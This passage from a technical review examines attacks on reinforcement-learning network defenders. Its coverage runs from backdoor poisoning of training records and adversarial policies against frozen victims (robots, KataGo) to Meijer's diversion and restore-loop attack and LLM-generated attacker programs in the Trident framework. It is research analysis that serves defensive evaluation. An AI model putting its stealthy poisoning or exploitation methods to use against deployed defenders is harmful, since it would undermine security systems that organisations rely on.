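The form of the messages made a large difference. The −218.4 comes from a team that shared its raw observations. Another team in the same traffic game had learned a code with four possible messages. The new method lowered that team's reward from −25.8 to −27.1 at worst, and the lowest reward under any method was −32.8.

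Each coded message is a pair of numbers such as (1, 1) or (1, −1). Any two different messages are at least 2 apart, but the attacker could move a message by at most 1. If the agents rounded each incoming message to the nearest valid one, they would undo almost every such change. The attacker would then have to replace one valid message with another, an all-or-nothing change like flipping an alert bit.

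### Backdoors

A backdoor is a form of poisoning designed to leave the policy's normal behavior intact. The attacker tampers with training so that the policy takes a particular action whenever it observes a particular pattern, called the trigger. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) demonstrated a backdoor on a CAGE 2 defender in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*.

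The attacker edits the records of each training episode before the defender learns from them. It finds steps where the defender did something useful, adds the trigger to the recorded observation, and replaces the recorded action with "do nothing". In the edited records, doing nothing when the trigger is present leads to a good outcome, so the defender learns to do that. The attacker also edits the rewards but keeps them within the range it has already observed, so a check for impossible rewards would not reveal the tampering. Earlier attacks, such as the one in *SleeperNets* (2024), rely on extreme rewards and often fail if the developer clips rewards to the normal range.

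The attacker altered 1% of the training steps, or about 50,000 out of 5 million. The resulting defender did nothing 93% of the time when the trigger was present, compared with less than 6% for the two earlier attacks that Rathbun and colleagues tried. With 0.5% of steps altered, the new attack succeeded about 30% of the time, and with 1.5% it always succeeded. Without the trigger, the defender's return stayed between about −44 and −51 at every level of tampering, so heavier tampering did not make the backdoor much easier to detect from the return.

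Rathbun and colleagues used an artificial trigger, an extra bit that they added to the observation and set to 1 to activate the backdoor. This kept triggered observations separate from normal ones, but no sensor in the simulated network produces that bit. A real attacker would need a trigger made of alerts that it could cause or falsify on demand and that ordinary activity would almost never produce.

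Experiments outside network defense suggest that such triggers are possible. In *BACKDOORL* (2021), an opponent in a two-player game activates the backdoor through its own moves, without altering the victim's input. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) uses a missing tile in the Atari game Breakout as a trigger. The pattern looks natural but cannot occur in normal play, and it evaded a defense that filters out unusual features of an observation. In the same paper's grid-world game, a trigger left traces in the policy's internal activations. A detector trained only on clean episodes caught up to 92% of the episodes with triggers, with 3% false alarms.

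Editing training records requires access to the developer's training setup. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) consider this impractical in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* and propose two routes that require less access. In one, the attacker plants malicious code in the component that stores training experience. Every policy trained with that component acquires the backdoor, so retraining does not remove it. In the other, the attacker edits the weights of a finished policy, without any training data, and could then upload the altered policy to a public repository. Both routes worked on six Atari games, but the study did not include a network defender. They are relevant to network defense because freezing a policy before deployment also preserves any backdoor already in it.

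### Who can write to the defender's data?

Most of these attacks work only if the attacker can change the data that the defender reads or learns from. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025), a paper on making reinforcement learning more robust, argues that tampering with sensor data is generally easier than altering an agent's actions or weights in real time. In a network, whether this is true depends on which data the attacker needs to change and where they come from. Han and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter readings and do not study how it would escape detection.

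A defender usually reads the output of other security tools. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) notes that existing tools already turn data from machines and network traffic into alerts. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, the defender also sends its responses through the server of one such tool, Wazuh. An attacker who controlled that server could probably rewrite every alert, but could also block the responses. As Molina-Markham and colleagues' objection suggests, such an attacker would have little reason to fool the defender's policy.

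An intruder that controls a single machine can falsify much less. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) describes what its defender reads on an operational network. Every five seconds the defender receives the number of recent alerts for each machine, whether the machine is running, and whether anything has touched a decoy or trap. An intruder with root access could plausibly silence the logs of the machine it holds. It would find it harder to suppress alerts from a network sensor that watches the machine's traffic from elsewhere, or records that a decoy on another machine keeps. (It could also write text of its own into a log, which matters mainly for defenders built on language models.)

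By this standard, some of the false readings in Han and colleagues' experiments are more realistic than others. When they restricted the 2018 attacker to four machines, the hidden intrusions were all on machines that the attacker held from the start, where it might well control the reports. The false alarms were on machines that started clean, where the attacker would have no such control, though it might set off real alerts through ordinary actions in the network. Every version of the attack on readings combined hidden intrusions with false alarms, so the experiments did not measure how much an intruder could achieve by hiding only the machines it already holds.

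## Can an attacker win with ordinary moves in the network?

An intruder who cannot tamper with the sensors can still look for ordinary moves that make the defender err. Researchers search for such moves by training an adversarial policy against the defender.

### Training against a frozen opponent

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) set out the method in *Adversarial Policies*. With the defender's policy π frozen and treated as part of the environment, the attacker faces a network that changes according to

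T_red(s′ | s, b) = Σₐ π(a | o) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

where b is the attacker's action, o is what the defender observes in state s, and the sum runs over the defender's possible actions a. Even an attacker that knew all the rules of the network would not know T_red, since that also depends on π, so it has to learn by trial and error.

An attacker can learn the defender's habits during training, just as it learns which exploits open a server. Suppose a defender restores a user machine whenever an intruder gains root access there. Gaining root access on that machine then reliably uses up the defender's next action. If that helps the attacker, training will tend to reinforce the move.

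The method works only if the defender stays the same while the attacker practices. Gleave and colleagues consider this realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. They also allow the attacker unlimited practice, which a real intruder would rarely get.

### Robots and Go

Gleave and colleagues tried the method in two-player games between simulated robots. The attackers trained for 20 million steps against frozen victims that had trained for at least 680 million. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. A normally trained blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in contorted positions, and the runner's policy responded badly when it observed them.

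A control experiment supports that explanation. The researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner by replacing it with a fixed value. The runner then lost 78% of its games against the normal blocker, up from 47%, but won 99% against the adversarial blocker. The adversarial blocker had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner observed, not by getting in its way.

Strange behavior alone was not enough to win this game. Blockers that moved at random or stayed still won less than 1% of the time. The result was less clear in a penalty shootout, where such opponents won 30% to 50% of their games. In a sumo game, where a player that falls over loses, the adversarial policy did worse than ordinary opponents against two of the three victims, winning only 62% and 45% of its games. Victims that controlled four-legged robots had fewer inputs than those that controlled humanoid ones,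 and were harder to exploit.

The robots were not expert players, so their weaknesses might have reflected poor training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version that searched 4,096 positions per move, which made it much stronger than the best human players. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not read its weights.

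The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the whole group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture. Yet the attacker plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs, while KataGo beats strong human players. Wang and colleagues regard this as evidence of a true exploit. If the attacker had simply become a better player than KataGo, it would have beaten the amateurs too.

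Extra search helped KataGo but did not solve the problem. At 10 million positions per move, which can take more than an hour, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. The strategy was also simple enough for a person to copy. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. An attacker who finds a weakness by practicing on a public program may therefore need very little access to the system it eventually attacks. (KataGo's developers later trained it on such positions, but a retrained attacker could still beat it in many games.)

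Network defense differs from Go in ways that could help either side. Both Go players see the whole board and choose from the same kinds of move. In CAGE 2, the attacker and defender have different actions and each sees only part of the network, and the attacker can waste turns trying actions that are not currently possible. The Go result makes it plausible that network defenders can be exploited, but does not establish how easily an attacker could find their weaknesses.

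### Mixing attacks with user-like activity

In 2021, Molina-Markham and colleagues at MITRE, a US research nonprofit, and the National Security Agency built a training framework called FARLAND, partly to study misleading moves in the network. They consider such moves a more realistic threat than rewritten logs. In their demonstration, the attacker tries to steal sensitive data from a network of ten machines.

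For each machine, the defender reads counts of events such as file copies, web requests, remote logins and failed requests. It can isolate a machine or move it to a honey network, a fake network that holds only fake data. The defender earns more reward for trapping the intruder than for isolating it, and is penalized for disturbing uncompromised machines.

When the attacker used only known techniques, the best-tuned defender learned to let it steal the fake data, and the defender's average reward approached its maximum of 1. When the attacker could also mix in actions that resembled those of ordinary users, it stole the real data most of the time, and the defender, with the same settings, did not learn a suitable policy.

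The defender was still learning when it faced this attacker, and *Network Defense is Not a Game* (Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley, 2021) presents the result as poisoning. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a defender that had finished training would fail in the same way.

The defender might also have failed without having a blind spot. It observes only event counts, and an attacker that imitates users well enough could produce nearly the same counts as they do. If so, no policy could reliably tell them apart from those counts, and the defender's failure would mean that the task had become harder. A test with more detailed observations could have helped to separate the two explanations.

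The attacker in this demonstration was also simpler than the one Molina-Markham and colleagues propose. Their proposed attacker would use a probabilistic model of the network to infer which actions were most likely to produce a chosen misleading observation. It could also replace programs on a compromised machine with fake ones, so that users' ordinary requests would fail and add misleading failures to the counts. The researchers leave a full study of this approach to future work.

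In *Network Defense is Not a Game*, Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley argue that developers should test defenders across a range of environments instead of a single fixed one, because attackers' techniques, users' needs and the defender's options all change. They add that the range must have limits because a defender could not learn to handle arbitrary behavior.

Testing against a variety of scripted attackers is useful, but it does not replace testing against an attacker that learns from the defender's responses. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024) describes a test of H-MARL Expert in CAGE 4 against four scripted attackers. None of them could discover that a particular move drew the defenders away from an important machine. The stealthy variant was less of a threat than the default because it spent so long scanning covertly before it tried an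 exploit.

### Meijer's attack on a CAGE 2 defender

In *The Art of Digital Deception*, a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, Meijer (2024) trained an attacker specifically to beat a frozen network defender. In its scenario, a customer buys a trained defender and installs it unchanged. The attacker can query this defender but cannot read its weights, alter its alerts or change its actions. The attacker has the same kinds of action as the scripted attackers B-line and Meander.

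Meijer first used PPO to train the defender for 4 million steps against both scripts, with a green agent active throughout. An earlier version had restored machines on nearly half its turns, even when the attacker did not have root access. Constant restores would make a real network unusable, so Meijer raised the penalty for a restore from 1 point to 5. The resulting defender performed about as well as the 12th-ranked entry in the original challenge.

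The attacker, also a PPO policy, could not learn directly against this defender. It had to work out which sequences of actions were possible while the defender kept undoing its progress. Meijer therefore trained it in two stages:

1. For 600,000 steps, the attacker practiced on a passive defender that watched the network but never intervened. By the end, it consistently disrupted the operational server within 25 steps.
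2. Meijer then put it against the real defender, where at first it never got beyond the first subnet. Meijer suggests that decoy services stopped it, since the passive defender had never used any. The attacker trained for another 2 million steps against the real defender, whose policy stayed fixed.

CybORG also needed repairs, because its developers had built this version for training defenders. For example, the attacker's observations did not change when the defender evicted it from a machine, so the attacker would have kept acting as if it still had access. Meijer corrected this and other faults that would have made the attacker's task confusing to learn.

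### The reward and the restore loop

Earlier work on adversarial policies usually set the attacker's reward to the opposite of the victim's. This did not work well in CAGE 2, because an attacker can lower the defender's return in many ways that bring it no closer to the operational server. The reward also gave the attacker too little guidance on the long sequence of moves needed to get there.

Meijer tried rewarding the attacker each time it gained new root access to a machine. This often produced a loop in which the attacker exploited a machine and gained root access, the defender restored the machine, and the attacker broke in again for the same reward. Meijer compares this to a denial-of-service attack, which makes a system unavailable to its users. The defender's own restores cause much of the disruption in this loop.

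If every exploit worked and the defender responded immediately, each cycle of the loop would take about two steps, so a 100-step episode could contain nearly 50 restores. The defender would lose almost 250 points under Meijer's penalty and almost 50 under the original one. This is only a rough upper limit for a loop on one machine, and Meijer does not report the actual loss.

Because the goal was to disrupt the operational server, Meijer changed the reward to steer the attacker out of the loop. Meijer raised the reward for disrupting the server from 10 points to 25, and added a few points for the first time the attacker scanned or exploited it, with much less for repeating those steps. An intruder who only wanted to cause downtime would have no reason to leave the loop, so a defender that passes a test of server protection might still be vulnerable to this attack.

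### What the trained attacker achieved

Meijer ran each attacker for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, with the green agent active and neither side learning. The last column gives the share of episodes in which the defender prevented any disruption of the operational server.

| Attacker | Defender's mean return | Attacker gained root access to the operational server | Defender prevented disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
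| Does nothing | 0.0 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Meander | −27.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| B-line | −23.4 | 0.5% | 99.7% |
| Trained attacker | −119.3 | 99.7% | 59.4% |

The trained attacker gained root access to the server in almost every episode but disrupted it in only about 41%, mainly because the defender acts first within each step and could restore the server in the same step that the attacker tried to disrupt it. The 59.4% of episodes without disruption therefore overstates how well the defender controlled the intrusion. An attacker that wanted to steal data from the server instead of shutting it down might have succeeded in nearly every episode.

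The attacker did better with more time. When Meijer extended the episodes to 150 steps, the defender prevented disruption in only 49.4% of them. Roughly one in six of the defenses that had held for 100 steps failed in the next 50. A real intruder would seldom face such a strict time limit.

The two scripted attackers also show why the return is an incomplete measure. The defender had a better return against B-line than against Meander, although only B-line reached the operational server. Meander spreads across many machines, and the small penalties for this added up to more than the penalties for B-line's rare successes.

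### Drawing the defender away

Meijer examined sample episodes to see how the trained attacker won. The defender usually responded to new root access on a user machine by restoring that machine, setting up a decoy on one of the supporting servers, or both. The attacker learned to use this response as a diversion, which works as follows:

1. The attacker already holds a supporting server from which it can reach the operational server.
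2. It goes back to a user machine and gains root access there again, although it does not need that machine to continue.
3. The defender responds to the user machine. Since it has only one action per step, it does not restore the supporting server in that step.
4. The attacker keeps its access to the supporting server and uses the extra step to advance.

Judged by the penalties alone, the defender's response is often a poor choice. A restore incurs a 5-point penalty, which takes 50 steps to offset on a user machine but only five on a supporting server. The defender should therefore normally deal with the server first if the alerts show that the intruder holds both machines. Its poor choices suggest a blind spot, though it may sometimes have lacked a clear alert about the server.

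The trained attacker also learned that it could attack the operational server from any supporting server it held. The scripts always attack from the one supporting server where gaining root access reveals the operational server's address. Varying the route is an ordinary improvement in attack strategy, and it would probably help against other defenders too.

The evidence for the diversion comes from watching episodes, so how much the diversion contributed to the result is unknown. Meijer says it was difficult during training to tell whether an apparently pointless action was deceptive or a mistake. About 7% of the trained attacker's actions were invalid, some because the defender had just changed the state of the target machine. A version of the robot experiment could help show whether the diversion matters, by hiding alerts about user machines from the defender at the moment of the diversion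 and checking whether it protects the server better.

### How far Meijer's result extends

With 1,000 episodes, random variation in the 59.4% figure is only about three percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is whether the result would hold for other defenders, because Meijer tested one attacker against one mid-ranked defender. Meijer hoped that a defender without rules tailored to the challenge would be harder to exploit, and suggests testing the attacker on the winning entries to find out. (*Trident* later applied a trained attacker to the leading CAGE 4 defenders.)

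The changed restore penalty adds to the defender's losses whenever the attacker provokes a restore, so the return of −119.3 is not directly comparable with published CAGE 2 scores. The change may also have made the defender slower to evict an intruder, in which case the original penalty would have produced a stronger defender. The share of episodes with a disruption is a more useful measure because it does not depend directly on the size of the penalty.

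Some of the attacker's success could also come from faults in the simulator. According to *CybORG++*, the original CAGE 2 code often fails to alert the defender to exploits on certain machines, and some of the defender's actions do not work as intended. Meijer fixed faults that affected the attacker's training but does not mention fixing these. A trained attacker could learn to prefer a machine where its exploits go unnoticed, and even an excellent defense policy might then fail.

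The two stages of training also don't settle whether the attacker exploited this particular defender. It improved enormously after training against it, but that training was also its first exposure to decoys, which almost any CAGE 2 defender uses. Running the finished attacker against a second defender would help separate general skill from exploitation of this one. Such tests now take less time, because *CybORG++* includes a simplified CAGE 2 that can train attackers and runs up to about 1,000 times faster when many episodes run in parallel.

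### A policy that withstood its best-responding attacker

Some learned policies withstand an attacker that trains against them. In *Two Can Play That Game*, Shah, Sinha and colleagues (2018) worked with the US Army Research Laboratory to attack a policy for handling security alerts. Each hour, the policy decides how many extra analysts to call in so that alerts do not wait too long for a first inspection. It does not evict intruders. It had learned to make these decisions while the number of alerts varied at random.

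The simulated security center normally receives about 1,919 alerts an hour and can inspect 1,920, so even a small surge creates a backlog. Over two weeks, the defender can use a reserve of 28,800 extra inspections. An average wait of more than four hours is unacceptable. Shah and colleagues froze the defender's policy and used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that generates extra alerts. They gave the attacker full information about the backlog and the defender's remaining reserve.

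In 500 simulated runs, an attacker with a budget of 28,800 extra alerts, equal to the defender's reserve, never pushed the average wait above three hours. The wait stayed at two hours or less 97% of the time. With 10% more alerts, the attacker exhausted the reserve and caused unacceptable waits in 22% of the hours.

A mathematical analysis by Shah and colleagues helps explain why the budgets matter so much. In it, the defender follows a simple rule and, whenever the backlog exceeds a set threshold, calls in just enough inspections to bring it back to the threshold. Each extra alert then uses up at most about one extra inspection, so an attacker cannot drain the reserve unless it has more alerts than the defender has inspections. Shah and colleagues prove that this rule keeps the backlog under control with high probability if the budgets are equal and the analysts work at a constant rate.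 An attacker with over 4,800 more alerts than the defender has inspections can force waits of nearly four hours whatever the defender does. The learned policy did better than the simple rule in their tests.

### Breaking an assumption

The researchers then looked for a weakness in the model itself. The defender has to call in extra inspections in batches of 60, because an analyst must work for at least 15 minutes. In the original model, the attacker also had to send alerts in batches of 60, although a real attacker wouldn't have to.

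Shah and colleagues let the attacker use batches of 30 and retrained it. It learned to send small numbers of alerts that triggered disproportionately large responses. Rounding up to a full batch could by itself make the defender use 60 inspections on 30 alerts. Once the reserve ran out, the attacker used its remaining alerts to build up the backlog. The average wait was unacceptable in 12% of hours, even though this attacker also had a daily alert limit.

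To repair the policy, the researchers added episodes of the new attack to its training, an idea borrowed from the double oracle method in game theory. That method repeatedly finds a best response to the current strategy, then a reply to that response. The retrained policy let a somewhat larger backlog build up before it called for help, and it kept the average wait at two hours or less 95% of the time. The researchers also trained attackers against it that used smaller batches of alerts, down to one at a time, and none did serious harm.

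The alert policy may have been easier to make robust because its problem is so small. Its only inputs are the backlog, the hours left and the remaining reserve. A CAGE 2 defender has far more inputs and actions, so there are many more situations in which it could have learned a poor response. This fits Gleave and colleagues' finding that victims with fewer inputs were harder to exploit, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause.

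In both the small-batch attack and Meijer's diversion and restore loop, the attacker makes a low-effort move that provokes a response requiring more effort, and the defender has only a limited number of responses. Developers could look for this weakness directly by measuring how much effort a defender puts into responding to each kind of provocation.

### A stronger attacker from outside the training set

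*The MAL Simulator* describes a test on a simulated network of 37 machines, using an attacker that had trained, but not against the defenders it faced. Two of the defenders had each trained for 2 million steps against three simple attackers, which explored the network at random, breadth-first or depth-first. One of these defenders trained with perfect alerts and the other with occasional false and missed alerts. A third defender followed a hand-written rule to shut off or restrict a machine as soon as an alert appeared there.

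The new attacker had learned separately to reach valuable data with as little wasted effort as possible. Every defender's return dropped significantly against this attacker, which reached more of its goals on average than any of the simple attackers did. The defender that had trained with unreliable alerts still had the highest average return.

The drop looks similar to the one Meijer found, but here the new attacker was probably just stronger. The hand-written defender also did much worse, and it could not have adapted too closely to the three simple attackers because it had not learned from any attacker. The researchers note that the new attacker moved faster and preferred to exploit software vulnerabilities, which involved fewer steps that the defenders could observe than guessing passwords did.

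These defenders already did poorly against simple attackers when alerts were unreliable. With a 1% rate of false and missed alerts, they received about three false alerts per step. The hand-written defender's return fell from −6,147 to −61,653, not far from the −81,336 for doing nothing. The best learned defender scored −60,355. An attacker trained against these particular defenders might lower their returns further, but the researchers leave that test to future work.

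## How do leading defenders fare against an attacker trained to beat them?

Meijer's attacker beat one mid-ranked CAGE 2 defender. In August 2026, Masukawa and colleagues used the Trident framework to train attackers against the leading CAGE 4 defenders with public code and against a CyberWheel defender. They wanted to address the use of attackers that never adapt, which McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) had listed in *SoK* among the most common flaws in evaluations of reinforcement learning for cybersecurity.

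Trident's attacker is a program written by language models. The models devise a strategy before an intrusion but do not choose individual actions during it. The program carries out the strategy for the whole episode.

### From old logs to a new attacker

Each round of training has five steps:

1. A summarizer condenses the log of a past episode in which a scripted attacker faced a learned defender. A CAGE 4 log averages about 110,000 characters, so simple rules first cut it down. They keep every successful exploit, privilege escalation and disruption, and a random sample of the scans and failures.
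2. The planner, a language model with 7 billion parameters, reads the summary and proposes a strategy.
3. The coder, another language model of the same size, turns the strategy into a Python program. If the program crashes in a quick check, the coder sees the error message and tries to repair it, up to three times.
4. The program controls the attacker for one full episode against a live defender, whose policy stays frozen.
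5. An automatic parser scores the log of that episode, and the training algorithm uses the score to adjust the planner. The other two models never change.

To supply the logs, Masukawa and colleagues recorded 13,744 episodes, using twelve scripted attackers in CAGE 4 and five in CyberWheel.

In CAGE 4, the program modifies three parts of the default attacker: the probability of each action, the priority of each machine, and the handling of new observations. In CyberWheel, it only selects which machine to attack next, and the simulator's standard attacker carries out the intrusion. Trident's attackers therefore use the same kinds of move as the scripts. The reward function deducts 10 points for each attempt in the code to read hidden information, such as which machines are decoys.

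### One decision per episode

A conventional reinforcement learning attacker chooses an action at each of the 500 steps in a CAGE 4 episode. If the episode goes well, the algorithm has to identify which actions helped, even though the benefit of an early action may appear only hundreds of steps later. Querying a language model for every action would also be very slow. Trident's planner proposes one strategy per episode, so its CAGE 4 training required only 2,400 strategies for each defender, over 1.2 million simulator steps.

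Masukawa and colleagues call this a contextual bandit problem, in which a learner sees some context, makes one choice and gets one reward. The context C here is the summary of an old log. The choice is a strategy, which becomes the attacker's code c, and training maximizes

J(θ) = E[R(c)], with c drawn from π_θ(c | C)

where θ stands for the planner's weights and R(c) is the score of the episode that c plays. Defenders usually train with c fixed, whereas Trident fixes the defender and searches for a better c.

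The attacker can still react to events during an episode, because the program can contain rules such as "if this fails, try that". But the planner cannot change the program until the episode ends. It also gets no direct information about which part of the program earned the score, so it has to learn that by comparing many programs.

### Learning from groups of eight

The training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The planner proposes eight strategies for the same summary, and each resulting program plays one episode. The algorithm then compares each score r with the rest of the group:

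A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r₈)) / std(r₁, …, r₈)

Suppose the eight programs score 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2, so the best program gets an advantage A of +2 and the worst gets −1.5. The algorithm makes the planner more likely to produce strategies with a positive advantage and less likely to produce ones with a negative advantage. The two programs that scored 5 have no effect. If all eight had the same score, the planner would learn nothing from that group.

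To keep the planner from changing too fast, the algorithm limits how much each update can gain from changing a strategy's probability and penalizes the planner for drifting from the original language model.

The attacker is scored on what it achieves, not on the defender's return. In CAGE 4, it earns 0.3 points each time it gains root access, 0.2 for a disruption, 0.1 for user-level access and 0.05 for a scan. It loses points for failed exploits and invalid actions, and a program that still crashes after its repairs scores −5. Across the CAGE 4 defenders, the correlation between the attacker's score and the defender's return was between −0.87 and −0.94, which makes the score a good substitute for measuring damage directly.

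An attacker gets more reward for root access than for disruption, and gets it each time it gains root, so it could raise its score through a restore loop like the one Meijer found. In CAGE 4 that would still hurt the defenders, who lose a point for each restore.

### Five defenders

Four of the defenders come from CAGE 4:

- The graph-network defender is a retrained version of KEEP. Rice and colleagues found that the copy stored with Trident's code records a larger network and different training settings from those in the paper. The stored files do not show whether that copy produced the published results.
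- H-MARL Expert uses a hand-written rule to choose between its sub-policies. Rice and colleagues confirmed that Trident's copy matches the released weights.
- HMARL4 is Masukawa and colleagues' label for a second hierarchical defender, which was already weak against the default attacker.
- The independent agents are five separate policies, each trained only on what it observes in its own part of the network.

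The fifth protects a 15-machine network in CyberWheel. Its return is positive because it earns points when the attacker wastes effort on decoys.

The table gives each defender's mean return, and a lower return means a stronger attack. Masukawa and colleagues ran 500 episodes per test in CAGE 4 and 188 in CyberWheel, and repeated each test in three independent runs.

| Attacker | Graph network | H-MARL Expert | HMARL4 | Independent agents | CyberWheel |
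|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default script | −202 | −133 | −941 | −171 | 4,575 |
| GPT-4o as planner | −351 | −192 | −845 | −324 | 1,919 |
| Untrained 7B planner | −499 | −598 | −1,701 | −436 | 2,108 |
| Untrained 7B planner, told to reason step by step | −367 | −200 | −738 | −341 | 1,729 |
| PPO attacker | −311 | −272 | −315 | −262 | −66 |
| Trident | −2,084 | −850 | −2,242 | −1,717 | 36 |

Every defender did far worse against Trident than against the default script. The graph-network defender and the independent agents lost about ten times as many points, H-MARL Expert about six times as many, and HMARL4 a little over twice as many. Masukawa and colleagues report an average degradation of 628% in CAGE 4, though such percentages depend heavily on how many points each defender lost to the default script.

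The four CAGE 4 defenders ranked in the same order against the default scripted attacker and an attacker trained to beat them. H-MARL Expert did best, followed by the independent agents, the graph network and HMARL4. Testing against the default script therefore ranked these defenders correctly, but it greatly understated how badly they could do.

The CyberWheel defender earns points when the attacker touches decoys, so its return will be near zero if the attacker avoids them. The fall from 4,575 to 36 therefore does not by itself show how many real servers the attacker disrupted.

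### How much did training against the defender add?

The untrained planner is the same 7-billion-parameter model with the same prompts, but it has not trained against the defender. It caused 65% of the extra loss that Trident caused against H-MARL Expert, 58% against HMARL4 and 54% in CyberWheel, but only 16% against the graph network and 17% against the independent agents. Much of the damage to the two hierarchies therefore came from a generally better strategy, which the planner could devise from a log and a description of the task. The other two CAGE 4 defenders suffered most of their extra loss only after the planner had trained against them.

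These shares probably flatter the untrained planner, because Masukawa and colleagues left out its programs that crashed, while Trident's results include its failures.

Despite being much larger, GPT-4o did less damage than the untrained 7B planner to all four CAGE 4 defenders. Masukawa and colleagues attribute this to their prompts, which they developed around the smaller model. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of what a current frontier model could do as the planner. Telling the 7B planner to reason step by step made it weaker in CAGE 4 and slightly stronger in CyberWheel.

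### The conventional attacker

The PPO attacker is a small neural network that chooses every action itself, much like Meijer's attacker. Masukawa and colleagues trained a separate one against each frozen defender for 4 million steps, over three times as many as Trident used in CAGE 4. These attackers did not do well against every defender, which suggests that practice against a fixed defender is not enough.

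In CyberWheel, the PPO attacker pushed the defender's return to −66, compared with 36 for Trident. That difference is small next to the roughly 4,600 points the defender lost, but the result shows that defeating this defender did not require a language model. The task may suit PPO because the network has only 15 machines and an episode lasts only 100 steps. The PPO attacker could also learn to choose each action, while Trident could choose only the targets.

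In CAGE 4, the PPO attacker did much less damage than Trident. Against HMARL4, it did less damage than even the default script, which uses fixed probabilities. The defender's return was −941 against the script and −315 against PPO. PPO failed to find an attack as good as the script, so its result does not show that HMARL4 is robust.

The attacker's results against all four CAGE 4 defenders fall between −262 and −315, which also suggests that its own limits mattered more than the differences between the defenders. One likely limit is that it had to choose among all combinations of action and machine, many of which were impossible at the time and wasted the turn if chosen. Trident mostly avoided this problem because its programs relied on the default attacker to carry out each move.

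Trident lowered H-MARL Expert's return to −850, whereas PPO lowered it to about −272. An operator who had tested the defender only with PPO would have underestimated how far a trained attacker could lower its return.

### What the attackers learned to do

Masukawa and colleagues highlight two behaviors of Trident's planner. In CyberWheel, the default attacker works through servers in the order it finds them and keeps falling for decoys. The planner proposed giving up on a machine after repeated failures, since these suggest a decoy. In CAGE 4, the planner shifted effort from exploring the network to machines the attacker already controlled, from which it could disrupt operations.

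They describe these behaviors as novel and as the planner's own discoveries, which is only partly right. One of the twelve CAGE 4 scripts that supplied the logs already gave machines with root access ten times the usual weight, and two others avoided machines where their actions had often failed. The planner may have picked up these ideas from its training material and then learned to combine and tune them. In most cases, though, it was not simply copying a strong example, since seven of the eight other scripts that Rice and colleagues ran against KEEP did less damage than the default attacker.

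The decoy result also depended on the reward. In CyberWheel's standard scoring, an attacker earns points for disrupting a decoy and the defender earns points for fooling the attacker. When Masukawa and colleagues trained the planner without a decoy penalty, it kept hitting decoys, so both sides' scores rose. It learned to avoid them only after the researchers deducted half a point for each contact. The planner still had to learn to recognize decoys, but the penalty gave it feedback during training that a real intruder might not get.

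Neither behavior obviously targets a flaw in one particular defender. Favoring machines already under control would be a sensible change against almost any defender. Rice and colleagues wrote an attacker by hand along these lines, and it lowered H-MARL Expert's score to about −843 and KEEP's to about −1,116.

### How stable the attack is

Masukawa and colleagues tested two parts of the design by removing them, using H-MARL Expert as the target. The table shows the defender's return in each of three training runs.

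| Version of Trident | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | −843 | −856 | −850 | −850 |
| No efficiency bonus | −885 | −856 | −768 | −836 |
| No repair of faulty programs | −646 | −1,358 | −741 | −915 |

The efficiency bonus rewards attackers that achieve more per step. Results varied more between runs without it, so Masukawa and colleagues conclude that it stabilizes training. This is doubtful because, under their formula, the bonus adds only 0.004 points per achievement in a 500-step episode. Gaining root access, for example, earns 0.304 points instead of 0.3. With only three runs of each version, the difference in variation could easily be chance.

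Removing the repair step had a larger effect. Two of the three runs produced weaker attackers than the full version, but the third produced one that lowered H-MARL Expert's score to −1,358. Masukawa and colleagues treat that run as an outlier and prefer the full version because it is consistent, which is reasonable for someone developing a training method. But an intruder could train several attackers and keep the strongest, so H-MARL Expert can lose at least 1,358 points an episode, well beyond the headline figure of 850.

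### Cost and limits

Masukawa and colleagues used three Nvidia H200 processors, which is modest hardware by the standards of AI research. Two trained the planner, and one ran the summarizer and coder. All three language models are small and publicly available. The simulators and the CAGE 4 and CyberWheel defenders are freely available too, though a private network's defender would be much harder to copy.

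Masukawa and colleagues wrote Trident's prompts, log-reading rules and rewards for these two environments, and they acknowledge that someone would have to adapt all of them by hand for another simulator. They also tested only one network size in CyberWheel, which can simulate more than 100,000 machines.

They trained a separate planner against each defender, so each column of the results involves a different attacker. They did not report how a planner trained against one defender performed against the others. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether a planner exploited a blind spot in its defender or was a stronger attacker in general.

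## Do the large losses prove that blind spots were exploited?

Masukawa and colleagues attribute Trident's success to blind spots left by training against scripted attackers. But a defender's return can also fall sharply because the attack is hard for any defender to stop, or because of a quirk in the simulator's mechanics or scoring. Four tests help distinguish these explanations.

| Test | Blind spot in one policy | Attack that is hard for any defender | Simulator quirk |
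|---|---|---|---|
| Run the best available defender against the same attacker | It loses far less | It loses about as much | It may lose less if it avoids the quirk |
| Run the attacker against other defenders | Most lose far less | All lose heavily | Losses depend on which defenders trigger the quirk |
| Retrain the defender on the attacker | It recovers much of the loss | It recovers little | It may learn to avoid the quirk |
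| Correct the simulator and repeat the experiment | The loss remains | The loss remains | The loss shrinks |

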